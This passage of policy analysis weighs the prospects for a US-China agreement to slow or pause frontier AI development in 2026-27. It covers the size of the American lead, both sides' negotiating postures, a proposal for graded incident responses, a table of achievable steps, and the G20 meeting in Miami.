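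Much depends on the size of the American lead, and American officials have given different impressions of it. In April 2026 Bessent dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up rapidly, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In June he described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to a report reproduced on Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, since a country can be well ahead and still fear being overtaken, and both are arguments for going faster.

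With a longer lead, the United States would give up a smaller share of its advantage by pausing. If the lead is a year, as Trump claims, and China keeps going, a 90-day delay uses up about a quarter of it. If the lead is only six months, the same delay uses up half. But an American government that feels secure has less need of a deal, while China has more. With a short lead, both sides may think they can win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. That may be the worst position for a pause, because the United States is afraid to slow down and China doesn't want to lock in second place.

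Each side also tends to see the other's willingness to talk as weakness. Bessent thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because it was behind. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and argued that more American controls would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. A government that believes the other side is negotiating from weakness will expect a better offer if it waits.

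American domestic politics may not help either. Some of the Democrats who won control of Congress want a halt, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". That could make American companies more willing to slow down. But Democrats have also signalled that they will press for stricter controls on chip exports, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. Such controls could make the Chinese government less willing to join a slowdown.

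### What the two governments could do next

McGuire thinks September's results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings but expected no substantive change from summits, because America had already chosen strategic competition. Neither man rules out small steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home.

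A Chinese proposal could lead somewhat further. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, favours graded levels of response over fixed red lines. At the lowest level, for example, the governments might only notify each other. At a higher one they might send experts or isolate the affected model, and at the highest they might suspend certain kinds of training. (These steps are an illustration, not Liu's own scale.)

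A country could dispute that it had crossed a red line as easily as a company can dispute that it has reached a trigger. A graded scale of incidents would let the two governments start with responses that are easy to accept and get used to reporting, but they could also assign every incident to the lowest level. The scale would be an if-then commitment only if its upper levels required a halt and someone other than the responsible country could decide that an incident had reached them.

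The judgements below are for 2027 and assume no disaster in the meantime.

| Step | What it needs | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| A working incident channel | Reporting duties for companies, a shared threshold and staff | Yes |
| A written text on humans and major military actions | Wording that both armies can live with | Yes, if it stays vague |
| Exchange of testing methods | Agreement on what to keep secret | Partly |
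| Graded responses to incidents | Agreement on who assigns the grade | The lower levels only |
| Notice before large training runs | Companies willing to reveal their plans to a rival state | Unlikely |
| Joint tracking of chips | Access to each other's sales and factory records | Unlikely while the chip dispute lasts |
| A shared speed limit or a pause | Inspections, and both leaders changing their minds | No |

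The incident channel and the dialogue resemble the early stages of Scher and colleagues' route to a halt. The record does not include the early joint work on tracking chips, which takes the longest and which the later stages depend on. To reach the hypothetical 2029 deal in Plan A, the two countries would have to get from an unfinished hotline to shared limits in about three years.

Governments have occasionally moved that fast. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. But both agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis, and each country could monitor the treaty from outside the other's territory. Trump and Xi have not faced a crisis of that size, and they have no comparable way to check whether the other country is complying with a limit on AI.

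Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for that meeting. Their most urgent business is trade, since they have yet to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could also put Bessent's military understanding in writing or announce that the incident channel is working. A limit on development would be a surprise, because Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" super intelligence.
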